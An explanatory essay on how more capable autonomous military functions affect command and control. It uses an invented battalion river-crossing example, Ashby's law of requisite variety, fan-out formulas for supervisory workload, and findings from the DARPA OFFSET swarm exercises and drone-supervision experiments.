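# How more capable autonomous functions complicate battle and burden command and control

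## Autonomous functions, command and control, and what makes a battle complex

An autonomous function is a task that a machine carries out without step-by-step human direction. Armed forces already use many of them, such as navigation that keeps a drone on course after it loses satellite signals, image recognition that picks out vehicles in a treeline, and software that matches drones to the roads they should watch. Command and control (C2) is the work of deciding what a force should achieve and making sure it pursues that goal, as well as the people, procedures and equipment needed to do so. As each function improves, a force that uses many of them might become easier or harder to command.

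On 1 October 2026 the acting Secretary of the US Army ordered faster work on autonomous functions, including artillery and missile fire, resupply by boat, clearing paths through obstacles, and reconnaissance. He wants units to have them by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

### Functions rather than weapons

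Public argument about military autonomy is mostly about "autonomous weapons", a phrase that is unhelpful to a commander. Diplomats have not agreed on a definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The British definition of 2017 was much stricter, requiring the system to understand a commander's higher-level intent and choose its own course of action from several.

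The two tests classify the same machine differently. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then flies into it. Since the early 1990s it has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters with no operator involved, so Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treats it as arguably autonomous under the American test. The think tank CEPA considers it automated and predictable, because a person sets its search area and radio frequencies beforehand and it cannot depart from them.

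A weapon can change category without any change to its hardware. The American manufacturer Anduril builds its Altius drones to complete a whole mission unaided, and markets them with an operator who watches and can step in. Yet Just Security reports that the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack.

Most of this trouble goes away if one asks which tasks a machine performs autonomously. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) took this approach in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), for which it catalogued 381 military systems. The report argued that autonomy as a general attribute of a system is an imprecise and perhaps meaningless idea, because people may control some of a machine's functions closely and others hardly at all. For example, a vehicle can steer itself across a field and still need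 a soldier's permission to fire.

There is a second reason to prefer the word "function", and for a headquarters it matters more. Much of what a headquarters must keep track of is not a weapon:

- Sensing functions combine data from cameras, radar or microphones and mark what looks like a target.
- Movement functions plan a route and follow it.
- Jamming functions detect hostile radio signals and drown them in noise.
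- Air-defence functions track incoming drones and missiles, rank them by threat and fire at them.
- Strike functions search for targets on the ground and attack them.
- Supply functions bring ammunition forward and take the wounded back.
- Planning functions assign vehicles to tasks, keep aircraft out of one another's way and propose courses of action.

Planning is the easiest of these to overlook because it involves no visible movement. *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and chooses targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, because the decision to strike will increasingly be made in that software rather than in the drone.

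An autonomous function's competence is separate from its operating limits. Competence is how well, how long and in what range of conditions the function works without help. Operating limits define where and when it may act, against which targets, and what it may do. Commanders can set very narrow limits on a very competent function, as users of the Altius reportedly do.

### Command, control and intent

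Command is the authority and responsibility to decide what a force is to achieve and within what limits. Control is narrower and means directing and correcting the force as it carries out those decisions. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Meaningful Human Command* that Australian doctrine separates what a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) from what a commander does, which is to decide and to lead. The distinction between command and control matters for machines because software can take over a good deal of control, while responsibility stays with people. Hepworth and colleagues hold that a chain of human decisions always leads up to the moment a system goes into action, and that responsibility runs along that chain.

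*Command and Control in the Future* (Black, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), a study for the UK Ministry of Defence, describes a long dispute over the phrase "command and control". Critics think it encourages rigid hierarchy. Others reply that some tasks need such hierarchy; nuclear deterrence, for example, is neither safe nor credible unless subordinates follow orders. The two sides disagree about how to run a force, but both accept that running one takes effort. This effort is the C2 burden, meaning the attention, time, staff and communications that people need to understand, predict and direct a force.

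Western armies say they prefer to delegate. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to the subordinate. The idea goes back some 150 years to the Prussian army. NATO has adopted it as its overall philosophy of command, the UK Ministry of Defence (2022) lists it as one of the three tenets of British doctrine, and the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* presents it as the Army's approach to command and control. Forces apply it unevenly, however, and some of the analysts whom Black and colleagues cite regard mission command as more myth than reality in most NATO forces.

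Mission command depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. Suppose a lieutenant has orders to block a road until noon so that civilians can leave a town, and finds that a flood has already cut the road. Blocking it is now pointless, but she can infer from the order's purpose that she should find the road the enemy will use instead. It is less clear whether a machine can take an order in this form, because the reader has to infer so much of the meaning.

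### Approval, veto and action without supervision

People can stand in three relations to an autonomous function, and the usual names for them refer to a decision "loop".

With a human *in the loop*, the function stops and waits for a person to approve the action. With a human *on the loop*, it acts by itself while a person watches and can veto or halt it. With a human *out of the loop*, it acts when nobody is able to intervene, either because a commander chose that or because the radio link is lost. These correspond roughly to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons.

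Each arrangement requires human attention in a different way. Approval takes an officer's time for every action, and the machine waits until it is given. A veto takes attention even when nothing goes wrong, because it is useful only if the person holding it is watching, understands what is going on and has time to act. Action without supervision takes no attention while it lasts, so all the thinking has to be done earlier, when someone sets the operating limits.

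Systems also switch between these arrangements, sometimes within one mission. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, operators chose the targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight and carry on after losing the radio signal, according to Just Security.

American policy is changing. Joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 anticipates a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. Humans would then veto actions rather than approve them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of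 Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, so the American definitions given here, which date from January 2023, may be superseded.

### Complicated and complex

Researchers who study systems distinguish between "complicated" and "complex", which mean much the same in everyday speech. The difference determines how far ahead a commander can plan.

A mechanical watch is complicated because it has many parts, but a watchmaker who knows them can predict exactly what will happen when someone turns the crown. Forty trucks on a fixed timetable are also complicated. The schedule is tedious to write, but anyone who has it can tell where each truck will be at six o'clock.

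If every driver can now pick a new route whenever the road ahead looks slow, each driver's choice changes the traffic that the others see. They change their routes in turn, and a jam may form on a back road that no one intended to crowd. The trucks and roads are the same as before, but the system has become complex because its parts react to one another, and knowing each driver well is no longer enough to predict the whole. The jam is emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that cannot be predicted by studying each member alone. It arises from couplings, which are links through which one part's behaviour changes what another does or can do. Couplings are often useful. A swarm, meaning a group of machines that coordinate among themselves and take their tasks as a group, could not work without them.

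Black and colleagues add another class, the complex adaptive system, whose parts also change their behaviour over time. Many analysts put warfare in this class, understandably, since an enemy controls many of the parts and is trying to spoil the plan. In such systems, effects need not be proportional to causes, so a small change may have no effect or may disrupt the whole system.

According to the same study, researchers have no agreed definition of complexity, and they lack robust measures of how well decisions work in systems of this kind, which makes it difficult to say whether military operations are becoming more complex or only complex in different ways. A claim that a new machine "makes battle more complex" therefore means little unless it is tied to something one can count, such as the number of couplings between functions or the minutes of an officer's attention that they take up.

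### Two expectations

One view is that better autonomy frees commanders, and the best evidence for it is how much labour drones need today. According to CSIS, it takes three to six people to hit a target in Ukraine with a single small strike drone: a pilot for each drone involved, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload and a commander to make the decision. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. No army can staff that growth indefinitely, and CSIS concludes that software is the only solution. CEPA likewise describes automating navigation and target identification as a way to relieve tired and overloaded operators.

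More autonomy may instead give commanders more to understand, predict and direct. A function that acts for itself can act wrongly, so somebody has to know what it is doing and be ready to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people still need to stay engaged with an industrial process after it is automated. In *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy*, Alberts (2017) expects that as autonomy rises, people will have more variables to monitor and will need more information and communications to do so.

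Alberts, a researcher at the US Institute for Defense Analyses, holds both views in the same paper. He says one of the greatest benefits of automation is that it frees people to think about other decisions. The two views are compatible, but neither is a measurement. The CSIS figure is the number of people the work takes now, not the number it would take with better software, so it doesn't test the remedy either.

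Much of the disagreement comes down to which quantity one watches. As a rough sketch, take the C2 burden to be

*burden = N × a + c*

where *N* is the number of machines, *a* is the attention that each one needs by itself, and *c* is the attention that goes on the couplings between them. Optimists watch *a*, which ought to fall as competence improves. Pessimists watch *N* and *c*. If better software halves the attention per vehicle and the army responds by buying three times as many vehicles, the first term rises by half, and that is before anyone has looked at how the vehicles affect one another. If the army keeps its fleet as it was and the couplings stay few, the optimists are simply right.

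### The running example: a battalion attack

This example and its numbers are invented. A battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers, attacks across a river at night. The commander's intent is to hold the far bank by dawn so that the rest of the brigade can cross, and to leave the village beside the bridge unharmed. Three officers supervise the battalion's 40 uncrewed vehicles and eight autonomous functions.

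| Function | What it does | Where it runs | Human role at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Steers each vehicle and routes it around obstacles | All 40 vehicles | None |
| Reconnaissance | Searches for the enemy and labels what it finds | 12 aircraft | Veto |
| Communications relay | Passes on radio traffic and shifts position to keep links open | 4 aircraft | None |
| Jamming | Disrupts enemy radio signals | 4 aircraft | Veto |
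| Air defence | Shoots down incoming drones | 4 ground vehicles | Veto |
| Strike | Finds targets and attacks them | 10 loitering munitions | Approval of each attack |
| Resupply | Brings ammunition forward and takes the wounded back | 6 ground vehicles | Veto |
| Planning | Assigns vehicles to tasks and proposes changes | Software at headquarters | Approval of each change |

Functions and vehicles do not match one to one. Navigation runs on every vehicle, and planning has no vehicle of its own but can redirect all 40. If the vehicles were divided equally, each officer would have about 13.

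CSIS counts three to six people per drone in Ukraine. At that ratio, 40 vehicles would need 120 to 240 people. The comparison is crude, since a supply vehicle needs less handling than a strike drone and the count includes pilots and engineers as well as supervisors. Even so, at the lower figure, the eight functions would have to do the work of 117 people for three officers to be enough.

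## How more capable autonomy makes an operation more complex

The ratio of thirteen vehicles per officer leaves out how the vehicles affect one another. In the battalion's attack, the jammers and the relay aircraft use the same radio spectrum, and the air-defence vehicles guard airspace full of the battalion's own drones. The loitering munitions depend on the labels that the reconnaissance function gives to what it detects. To foresee trouble, the three officers need to know these links as well as the machines they connect.

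### How the eight functions affect one another

Some of the links in the invented attack run through a shared resource. Others run through information or orders.

| Link | Functions | What can happen during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Radio spectrum | Jamming and communications relay | Noise meant for the enemy weakens the battalion's own links, and the relay aircraft move to restore them |
| Satellite signals | Jamming and navigation | Vehicles near a jammer lose their position and slow down |
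| Airspace | Air defence and strike | Loitering munitions above the river look like incoming enemy drones |
| Information | Reconnaissance and strike | The strike function treats a mislabelled tractor as a target |
| Supplies | Air defence and resupply | Heavy firing empties the launchers and draws supply vehicles towards the crossing |
| Orders | Planning and reconnaissance | The software sends an aircraft to a new area and leaves a gap in the old one |

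One function's action can also affect several others in turn. Suppose the jammers switch frequency to stop an enemy drone, and the noise weakens the link between headquarters and the far bank. A relay aircraft moves east to restore the link, which puts it in an air-defence vehicle's line of fire. That vehicle holds its fire, so a second enemy drone gets through and destroys a supply vehicle. The planning function then proposes replacing it with a vehicle that was on its way to collect wounded soldiers. An officer who sees only this proposal sees a supply problem, although it began with a jammer and no function malfunctioned.

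### Why better functions can add complexity

When software takes work off a crew, the force tends to find new work for that crew. *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (Hughes, 2020) describes this pattern in fighter cockpits. Flying a fighter once took all of a pilot's attention. As aircraft became easier to fly, radar and missiles took up the attention this freed. As those became easier to use, guided weapons, stealth and electronic attack arrived, and commanders expected more of the pilot each time. In bombers, the air force instead used the reduced workload to cut crews from nearly a dozen people to two.

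Hughes, a US Air Force pilot, writes from experience and does not measure workload. His history shows that forces reuse the attention they save, but it does not show that the total load rises. Black and colleagues suggest a related reason why commanders may feel more burdened: new technology raises expectations of a military's capabilities faster than existing ways of running the military can meet them. In both explanations, the extra load is partly a choice.

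More capable functions also tend to have more possible behaviours. An air-defence function that can only fire or hold fire has two. If it can also jam, change position and pass a target to a neighbour, it has five. Eight functions can combine their behaviours in 256 ways if each has two, and in 390,625 ways if each has five. Most of these combinations are harmless and many could never occur, but someone has to work out which ones matter.

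The user of an older automatic weapon knows roughly where it will fire and what will trigger it. *Increasing complexity*, a report by Kayser and Pletsch (2023) for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives the examples of Goalkeeper and Phalanx, which shoot down incoming projectiles. These systems stay in one position with their users close by, and they react to simple targets in the sky. The report lists four developments that make weapons harder to predict: artificial intelligence, more complex target recognition, machines that cooperate in swarms, and greater mobility. Together these can widen a weapon's scope until its user no longer knows exactly when or where it will attack.

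At a constant speed, the area a drone can reach grows with the square of its flight time. A drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour for ten minutes can end up anywhere within 10 kilometres of its launch point. If a better battery keeps it up for an hour, the radius is 60 kilometres and the area is 36 times as large. More of the force's other machines will be inside that area, and conditions have more time to change after the last human decision. Kayser and Pletsch want a treaty to limit the area and duration of such missions. PAX campaigns for that treaty on legal and moral grounds, but the same limits would also help a commander keep track of the drones.

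Machines that work in the same area also compete for space. *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots (2025)* describes a critical density beyond which adding robots lowers the whole group's performance by causing traffic jams and bottlenecks. In tests for *Distributed Predictive Flocking for a Swarm of Miniature Vibration-Driven Robots (2026)*, contacts between robots in a confined arena rose 87-fold when their number doubled from 50 to 100. The number of contacts also depended on the task. In one comparison, robots that circled a stimulus made about 350 contacts, while robots that simply kept together made about 2,700. In larger swarms, the robots that headed straight for the stimulus collided most, since they all converged on one spot.

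The collision rate of tiny robots in a box is a poor guide to how often military drones would collide, but the reason for the collisions carries over better. Machines that all head for one bridge will meet more often than the same machines spread along a riverbank. Competition for spectrum, targets and supplies works in much the same way. Two munitions may pick the same vehicle and waste one warhead, or every launcher may request ammunition in the same five minutes.

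Finally, events move faster. If the jamming and relay functions take turns reacting to each other every two seconds, they can make 15 moves in the half minute an officer needs to read and understand a warning. Hughes expects weapons travelling at several times the speed of sound to push forces towards automatic responses, until human approval becomes a foregone conclusion. Black and colleagues see a similar risk in headquarters software, where AI meant to reduce complexity may work too fast for people to keep up.

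### Counting the pairs and finding the ones that matter

A set of *n* functions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. The battalion's eight functions make 28 pairs. Sixteen would make 120, so doubling the functions more than quadruples the pairs. The battalion's 40 vehicles make 780 pairs. If easier handling led it to run 120 vehicles, there would be 7,140.

These figures are the maximum number of pairwise couplings. Two supply vehicles on roads 5 kilometres apart, for example, will probably never affect each other. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby observed that large systems in nature tend to consist of smaller systems that are only loosely linked. In a system such as a herd of cattle, the animals affect one another much less than the limbs of a single animal do.

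A commander can create this kind of looseness on purpose. Suppose the battalion divides its 40 vehicles into five groups of eight and gives each group its own area and frequencies. Each group then contains 28 pairs of vehicles, or 140 in all, and there are ten pairs of groups. The officers have 150 relationships to think about instead of 780, provided the groups stay apart.

A staff can find the pairs that matter more quickly by starting from what the functions share than by going through all 28 pairs. It can list each block of airspace, radio frequency, road, ammunition stock and data stream, and note which functions use it and when. It can then drop the pairs that share nothing. For the rest, the staff should ask how much the link could harm the commander's intent and how long anyone would have to correct it. A jammer that confuses a supply vehicle in an open field delays it by a few minutes,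 whereas a false label that reaches a munition near the village could defeat one of the two purposes of the attack within seconds.

This list goes out of date when the plan changes. Two functions that were unrelated on the near bank may both need the bridge an hour later. Some conflicts also do not appear in a written list.

### Congestion in the OFFSET exercises

Field measurements of such conflicts come from OFFSET, a programme in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had teams run large swarms through mock towns. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, studied one team's fleet of 183 vehicles (139 multi-rotor drones and 44 ground robots), all directed by one person. DARPA kept the launch area small so that the teams would have to deal with crowding.

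The vehicles' satellite positioning could be off by up to 5 metres, although no drone was more than 40 centimetres across. The team had planned for 240 vehicles, but at the minimum safe distances it had set, the launch area would fit only 130 at the first site it considered and 206 at the second. A drone that could not find a clear path hovered while it kept looking, which drained its 10-to-20-minute battery.

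For one shift of the final exercise, the team set out 91 vehicles and deployed 74 of them, many more than once. Brown and Adams counted 241 drone blockages of a minute or less in the first hour, an average of about four every minute. Of these, 195 lasted under 30 seconds. Very few blockages lasted longer than a minute. The drones kept replanning by themselves, and the human commander also moved some of them to a different height and cancelled the tasks of others.

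Minutes with more orders tended to have more new blockages, with a correlation of about 0.45. Orders may have caused congestion by putting more drones into the air, but the commander also gave orders to clear congestion, and the correlation alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Before the exercise, Brown and Adams had run 1,600 simulated missions in which 60 drones surveyed 12 buildings. They changed the gaps between drones and the number of launch waves, which left 90 seconds apart. Several things affected the total time that drones spent blocked:

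- Gaps of 4 or 5 metres reduced it compared with gaps of 2 metres.
- Two launch waves were better than one, and in some plans three were better still.
- Too many waves could make congestion worse again.
- A honeycomb layout, which saves space on the ground, increased it.

The best number of waves depended on the plan. Brown and Adams tried two sets of buildings in the same mock town, with no obvious difference in how the buildings were spread. Blocked time was lowest with two waves for one set, but kept falling up to three waves for the other. A rule of thumb from one mission could therefore fail on the next, even with the same drones and launch area.

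When congestion was at its worst, the number of separate blockages was often at its lowest, because drones stuck at the launch area never got far enough to encounter new ones. Brown and Adams concluded that total blocked time is the better measure. A headquarters that judged congestion by the number of warnings could miss it when it was most severe.

Simulation was useful for finding these conflicts in advance. When Brown and Adams replayed the real shift's plan, the simulated blockages matched the real ones well in timing and very well in duration. However, the simulator wrongly produced a large cluster of drones blocking one another around a fortified building. In the exercise, the mock defenders knocked drones out there before a queue could form.

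The study supports a narrower claim than "more autonomy means more complexity", because much of the trouble came from the drones' limited abilities. The drones were cheap, could not reliably sense and avoid one another, and could estimate their positions only roughly. Better navigation would let them be spaced more closely and would remove some of the couplings. The team had accepted these weaknesses to afford a large swarm, so the crowding came from both the number of drones and their limited abilities.

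### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby worked out a general limit on control that applies however clever the controller is. He used the word *variety* for the number of different states something can be in. In his scheme, a disturbance occurs, a regulator chooses a response, and the two together produce an outcome. The regulator, which may be a person, a machine or an organisation, is meant to keep the outcome within acceptable bounds.

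Suppose there are nine possible disturbances and three possible responses, and that any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. The regulator can produce the same outcome for the first three disturbances by answering each with a different response. At the fourth it has to reuse a response, and that brings a new outcome. So at least 9 ÷ 3 = 3 different outcomes will occur, whatever the regulator's strategy. On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction:

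*V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)*

This is the law of requisite variety. It follows from the arithmetic of the table of outcomes, so no invention can overcome it.

If the battalion's officers face 64 situations that each need a different response, but can give only eight distinct orders, at least eight different outcomes remain, and some of them could be bad. Often, though, not every situation needs its own response. In *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 2001), Heylighen and Joslyn stress an additional term for buffering, meaning anything that weakens disturbances without a deliberate response. They reject the popular version of the law, that a controller always needs at least as much variety as its surroundings. A bacterium, for example, finds food and avoids poison with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. If each of the officers'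 orders works equally well in four situations, the minimum falls from eight outcomes to two.

The regulator also needs information about which disturbance has occurred, so its communications limit how well it can regulate. In an exercise by Ashby, a general faces ten enemy divisions, and describing each division's manoeuvres takes a million bits a day (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). He has ten signallers, who each receive 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they can bring him 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 percent of the 10 million he needs for complete control. He can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day.

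Under the law, adding to a commander's many autonomous functions can both help and hurt, because each new function offers new responses but also brings new disturbances through its couplings. Going from eight functions to sixteen gives the battalion eight more tools and 92 more pairs that could interfere. The officers gain control if few of those pairs interfere, but they may lose it if many do.

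Ashby described three options for a regulator that falls short. It can accept a wider range of outcomes, so the commander might settle for holding the far bank by eight o'clock instead of dawn. It can acquire more capacity, such as extra officers, better links or more software. Or it can look for constraints, which are regularities that make the real variety smaller than it first appears. Dividing the vehicles into five separate groups imposes such a constraint. Nobody can list all the disturbances of a battle, so the battalion cannot use the law to calculate how many officers it needs, but the law does rule out any plan in which a few people personally correct everything.

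### When machines can absorb the complexity

Ashby's law allows machines, rather than people, to supply the variety. They could deal with the added complexity among themselves and show the officers a simple picture, which is the best reason to doubt that more autonomy must increase the C2 burden. For example, Ashby pointed out that a good autopilot keeps a flight so smooth that passengers cannot tell whether it is gusty outside. He also showed that a perfect regulator gives complete control to whoever sets its target, because disturbances no longer affect the result.

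Automation can save people a great deal of work. In another of Ashby's examples, twenty people have to keep 2,000 rooms at the right temperature and humidity. They may well fail if they adjust every room by hand, but they can succeed by maintaining air-conditioners that do the adjusting. Each person then takes care of 100 rooms without tracking the conditions in any of them.

Robotics research offers some support for this. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design (2026)* describes robots that steered by sight, using behaviour learned in training. Dense groups cleared their own traffic jams without exchanging messages, but the rate of collisions between robots rose considerably with crowding and reached almost 35 percent for one controller. Such collisions matter more for a drone carrying explosives than for a small robot on the ground.

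Air-conditioning is well suited to automation because the same disturbances recur daily, a thermometer shows whether the machine is succeeding, and nobody is trying to defeat it. Many military functions have a similar core. Keeping a drone level, steering around trees and holding a radio link open all involve frequent, similar disturbances and have a clear measure of success. A commander can reasonably leave these tasks to machines and watch only for exceptions.

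New situations add to the difficulty. Hughes argued in 2020 that AI needs either fixed rules or large data sets, and that war suits neither because it keeps producing novel situations. Models have since become far more general, but an enemy can still look for the cases they handle badly.

Several good regulators can also work against one another. If two air-conditioners in one room are set to 18 and 24 degrees, each counteracts the other and both run at full power. The battalion's jammers and relay aircraft can conflict in the same way, each doing its own job well while making the other's harder. Coordinating software could resolve the conflict, but it would need information from both and a link to both, which jamming may cut. The autopilot comparison omits this problem because it involves only one regulator steadying one aircraft.

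The relief also lasts only as long as the force does not spend it on a larger fleet or harder missions.

A good regulator hides disturbances, which is helpful unless someone needs to know about them. Kayser and Pletsch compare the user of a weapon with the driver of a car, who does not need to understand the engine but must know what the controls will do. They say the user of an autonomous weapon has to know what might trigger an attack and what is present in the area, and must be able to set limits. A display can therefore omit how the weapon works internally, but it must show what might trigger an attack. If a relay aircraft shifts 200 metres to keep a link open, no officer needs to know. If a loitering munition shifts its search area by the same distance, it may end up over a village, and an officer has to know before it gets there.

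## Estimating how many autonomous systems one person can supervise

Each of the three officers in the battalion's attack supervises about 13 vehicles. Whether that is too many depends on how often each vehicle needs help and how long the help takes. Robotics researchers combine these two quantities into an estimate called fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise at an acceptable standard.

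### The fan-out formula

An early method for estimating this number came from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). A robot that nobody is attending to makes progress until it meets an obstacle, drifts off course or finishes its task and stops. Its neglect time (NT) is how long it works unattended before its performance drops below a level the user will accept. The interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to put it back on course. The person spends most of that time thinking rather than pressing buttons, which makes IT hard to measure.

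A vehicle that works alone for NT and then needs a person for IT repeats a cycle of length NT + IT. In each cycle it takes up the fraction IT/(NT + IT) of that person's time. The person has no time left once the fractions for all the vehicles add up to one, so the largest number of vehicles is

*FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1*

If each of the battalion's vehicles can work alone for ten minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is 10/1 + 1 = 11 vehicles per officer. At any moment, ten vehicles are working alone while the officer deals with the eleventh. Three officers could supervise 33 of the battalion's 40 vehicles.

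The estimate of eleven vehicles is a best case because it assumes the officer is busy every second. Studies cited by the engineers Cummings and Mitchell found that people perform much worse when they are busy more than 70 percent of the time. Within that limit, the officer in the example could supervise seven vehicles.

Neglect time also depends on the task and the place. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a simple robot that drives in a straight line until something stops it. It stops sooner where there are more trees and rocks per square metre. A supply vehicle with a neglect time of ten minutes on a training ground might have only three on a shelled road, which would reduce fan-out from 11 to 4. A slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but slowing the vehicle down would delay urgent ammunition.

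The formula assumes that all the machines are alike. For a mixed force, one can add up the fraction of an officer's time that each machine takes. A loitering munition that needs two minutes of attention after every eight takes 20 percent, while a supply vehicle that needs one minute after every 24 takes 4 percent. One officer could supervise five munitions or 25 supply vehicles. The battalion's ten munitions would fully occupy two of its three officers.

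Fan-out's other assumption, that the machines do not affect one another, is harder to correct for. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* distinguishes independent robots, for which fan-out was designed, from robots that must coordinate closely under a person's management. When robots must coordinate this way, the work grows faster than their number. In the earlier sketch of the C2 burden, *N × a + c*, fan-out accounts for *N × a* but omits the couplings in *c*.

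A unit can also measure fan-out directly. Olsen and Goodrich suggest adding robots until the team's results stop improving, or giving a person more robots than anyone could handle and measuring the average number working. Both methods can mislead if the task, rather than the supervisor, limits how many robots are useful or able to work. For example, two robots are enough for two targets, and a crowded launch area can hold robots back however good their supervisor is.

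### Adding the time that vehicles spend waiting

Several vehicles may need help at the same time. If three get stuck at once and the officer takes a minute to help each one, the second waits one minute and the third waits two. A vehicle may wait longer if the officer has not noticed that it is stuck.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added these delays to the formula:

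*FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1*

Here WT is the wait time, made up of time in the queue and time before the person realises there is a problem. IT includes the time a vehicle waits while the person works out what to do with it.

The revised formula includes waiting time in the denominator because a vehicle is below standard during both the wait and the repair, even though the officer does no work on it while it waits. The formula gives the number of vehicles at which, on average, one is below standard at any moment.

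In the battalion, a one-minute wait reduces fan-out from 11 to 10/(1 + 1) + 1 = 6, so three officers can supervise only 18 of the 40 vehicles.

The formula treats the wait as a known number, but the wait grows as vehicles are added. Queueing theory gives an idea of how fast, if problems arise at random and most are short while a few take much longer. With the same averages of ten minutes alone and one minute of attention, a vehicle would queue for about 0.6 minutes if the officer had six vehicles and 2.1 minutes with eleven. With eleven, two or three would be off course at any time. Problems the officer fails to notice would add to that number. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit, not as an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person can control.

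### The experiment with four aircraft

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences. Nine were serving or trainee officers, and none had operated real drones. The aircraft flew themselves, while the participants rerouted them when targets or threats changed and made sure that each one armed and fired at the right place and time. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes and one with 13.

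The participants had one of four decision aids, with three people using each:

- a table of targets and times;
- the same information as a coloured timeline;
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them;
- the timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the participant had 30 seconds to veto.

In the busier session, including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the aid. The smallest reduction, 36 percent, came with automatic firing, where people managed only the exceptions. The one-minute wait in the battalion example reduces fan-out by 45 percent, which is within the experiment's range.

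Most of the waiting came from problems that nobody had noticed, which caused 63 percent of it in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Queues caused the least. For example, some participants forgot to fire at a target and left an aircraft circling over it, and some let an aircraft fly into a danger area while they were doing nothing else. A faster way of giving orders would not have helped with these unnoticed problems.

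The aid that offered suggestions did worst in the busier session. Its users became absorbed in rearranging the schedule to remove busy periods the software predicted, and lost track of what the aircraft were currently doing. According to the revised formula, they could not effectively control even the four aircraft they had.

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a fuller account of the experiment, reports that automatic firing had the best results on several measures but also led to more mistaken attacks on friendly targets. A commander who replaces approval with a veto may therefore increase fan-out but reduce safety, and the formula would reflect only the increase in fan-out.

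With three people per aid, the exact percentages are uncertain. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, and the four aircraft were identical and independent, with no jammer to cut radio links. The finding that unnoticed problems accounted for most of the waiting is more dependable, because it held in both sessions and did not differ significantly between the aids.

### What better autonomy does to the estimate

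The obvious way to raise fan-out is to build vehicles that can work alone for longer. The table shows the effect on the battalion if better software doubles the neglect time to 20 minutes. All the values are invented.

| Situation | NT (minutes) | IT (minutes) | WT (minutes) | Fan-out | Vehicles covered by three officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles, no waiting | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 33 |
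| Original vehicles with waiting | 10 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| Better autonomy, same kind of problems | 20 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 33 |
| Better autonomy, harder problems | 20 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Enough to cover all 40 vehicles | 26 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 42 |

If the remaining problems are like the old ones, the improvement nearly doubles the number of vehicles each officer can handle. If they take twice as long to solve and vehicles wait twice as long for attention, that number does not increase.

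The second outcome is plausible because software usually learns to solve the easy problems first. Suppose a vehicle used to need an officer's help with fallen branches and with groups of people who might be civilians. Once it can drive around branches, it needs help only with the people, and the officer takes longer to decide what to do about them. The officer may also need time to catch up on what the vehicle has been doing after not thinking about it for 20 minutes.

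Olsen and Goodrich give another reason neglect time and interaction time may rise together. They imagine a robot that accepts instructions as statements in formal logic and can then reason and act alone for a long time. Writing those statements might take so much effort that the robot would need more of its operator's attention overall than a simpler one would.

These effects are not inevitable, because better software can also explain a problem clearly and propose a solution, which would reduce interaction time. A manufacturer that advertises a longer neglect time has given buyers only one of the three numbers they need.

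### What the operator believes about the machine

Neglect time also mixes how long a robot can work alone with how long its operator thinks it can. Olsen and Goodrich noticed that people who distrust a robot step in early, which makes a capable robot appear to have a short neglect time.

In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) built a model that separates potential fan-out from actual fan-out. The robot's ability sets the potential fan-out, which is an upper limit. Actual fan-out falls further below that limit the more the operator misjudges the robot's ability.

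An officer who misjudges how long vehicles can work alone may supervise too few or too many. The battalion's vehicles can work alone for ten minutes and then need one minute of attention, so one officer can keep eleven working without delays. An officer who believes that they last only five minutes returns to each one too early and has time for only six. An officer who believes that they last 15 minutes can take on 16, but each then stands idle for five minutes in every 16. Only ten are working at any moment, the same number as with eleven vehicles.

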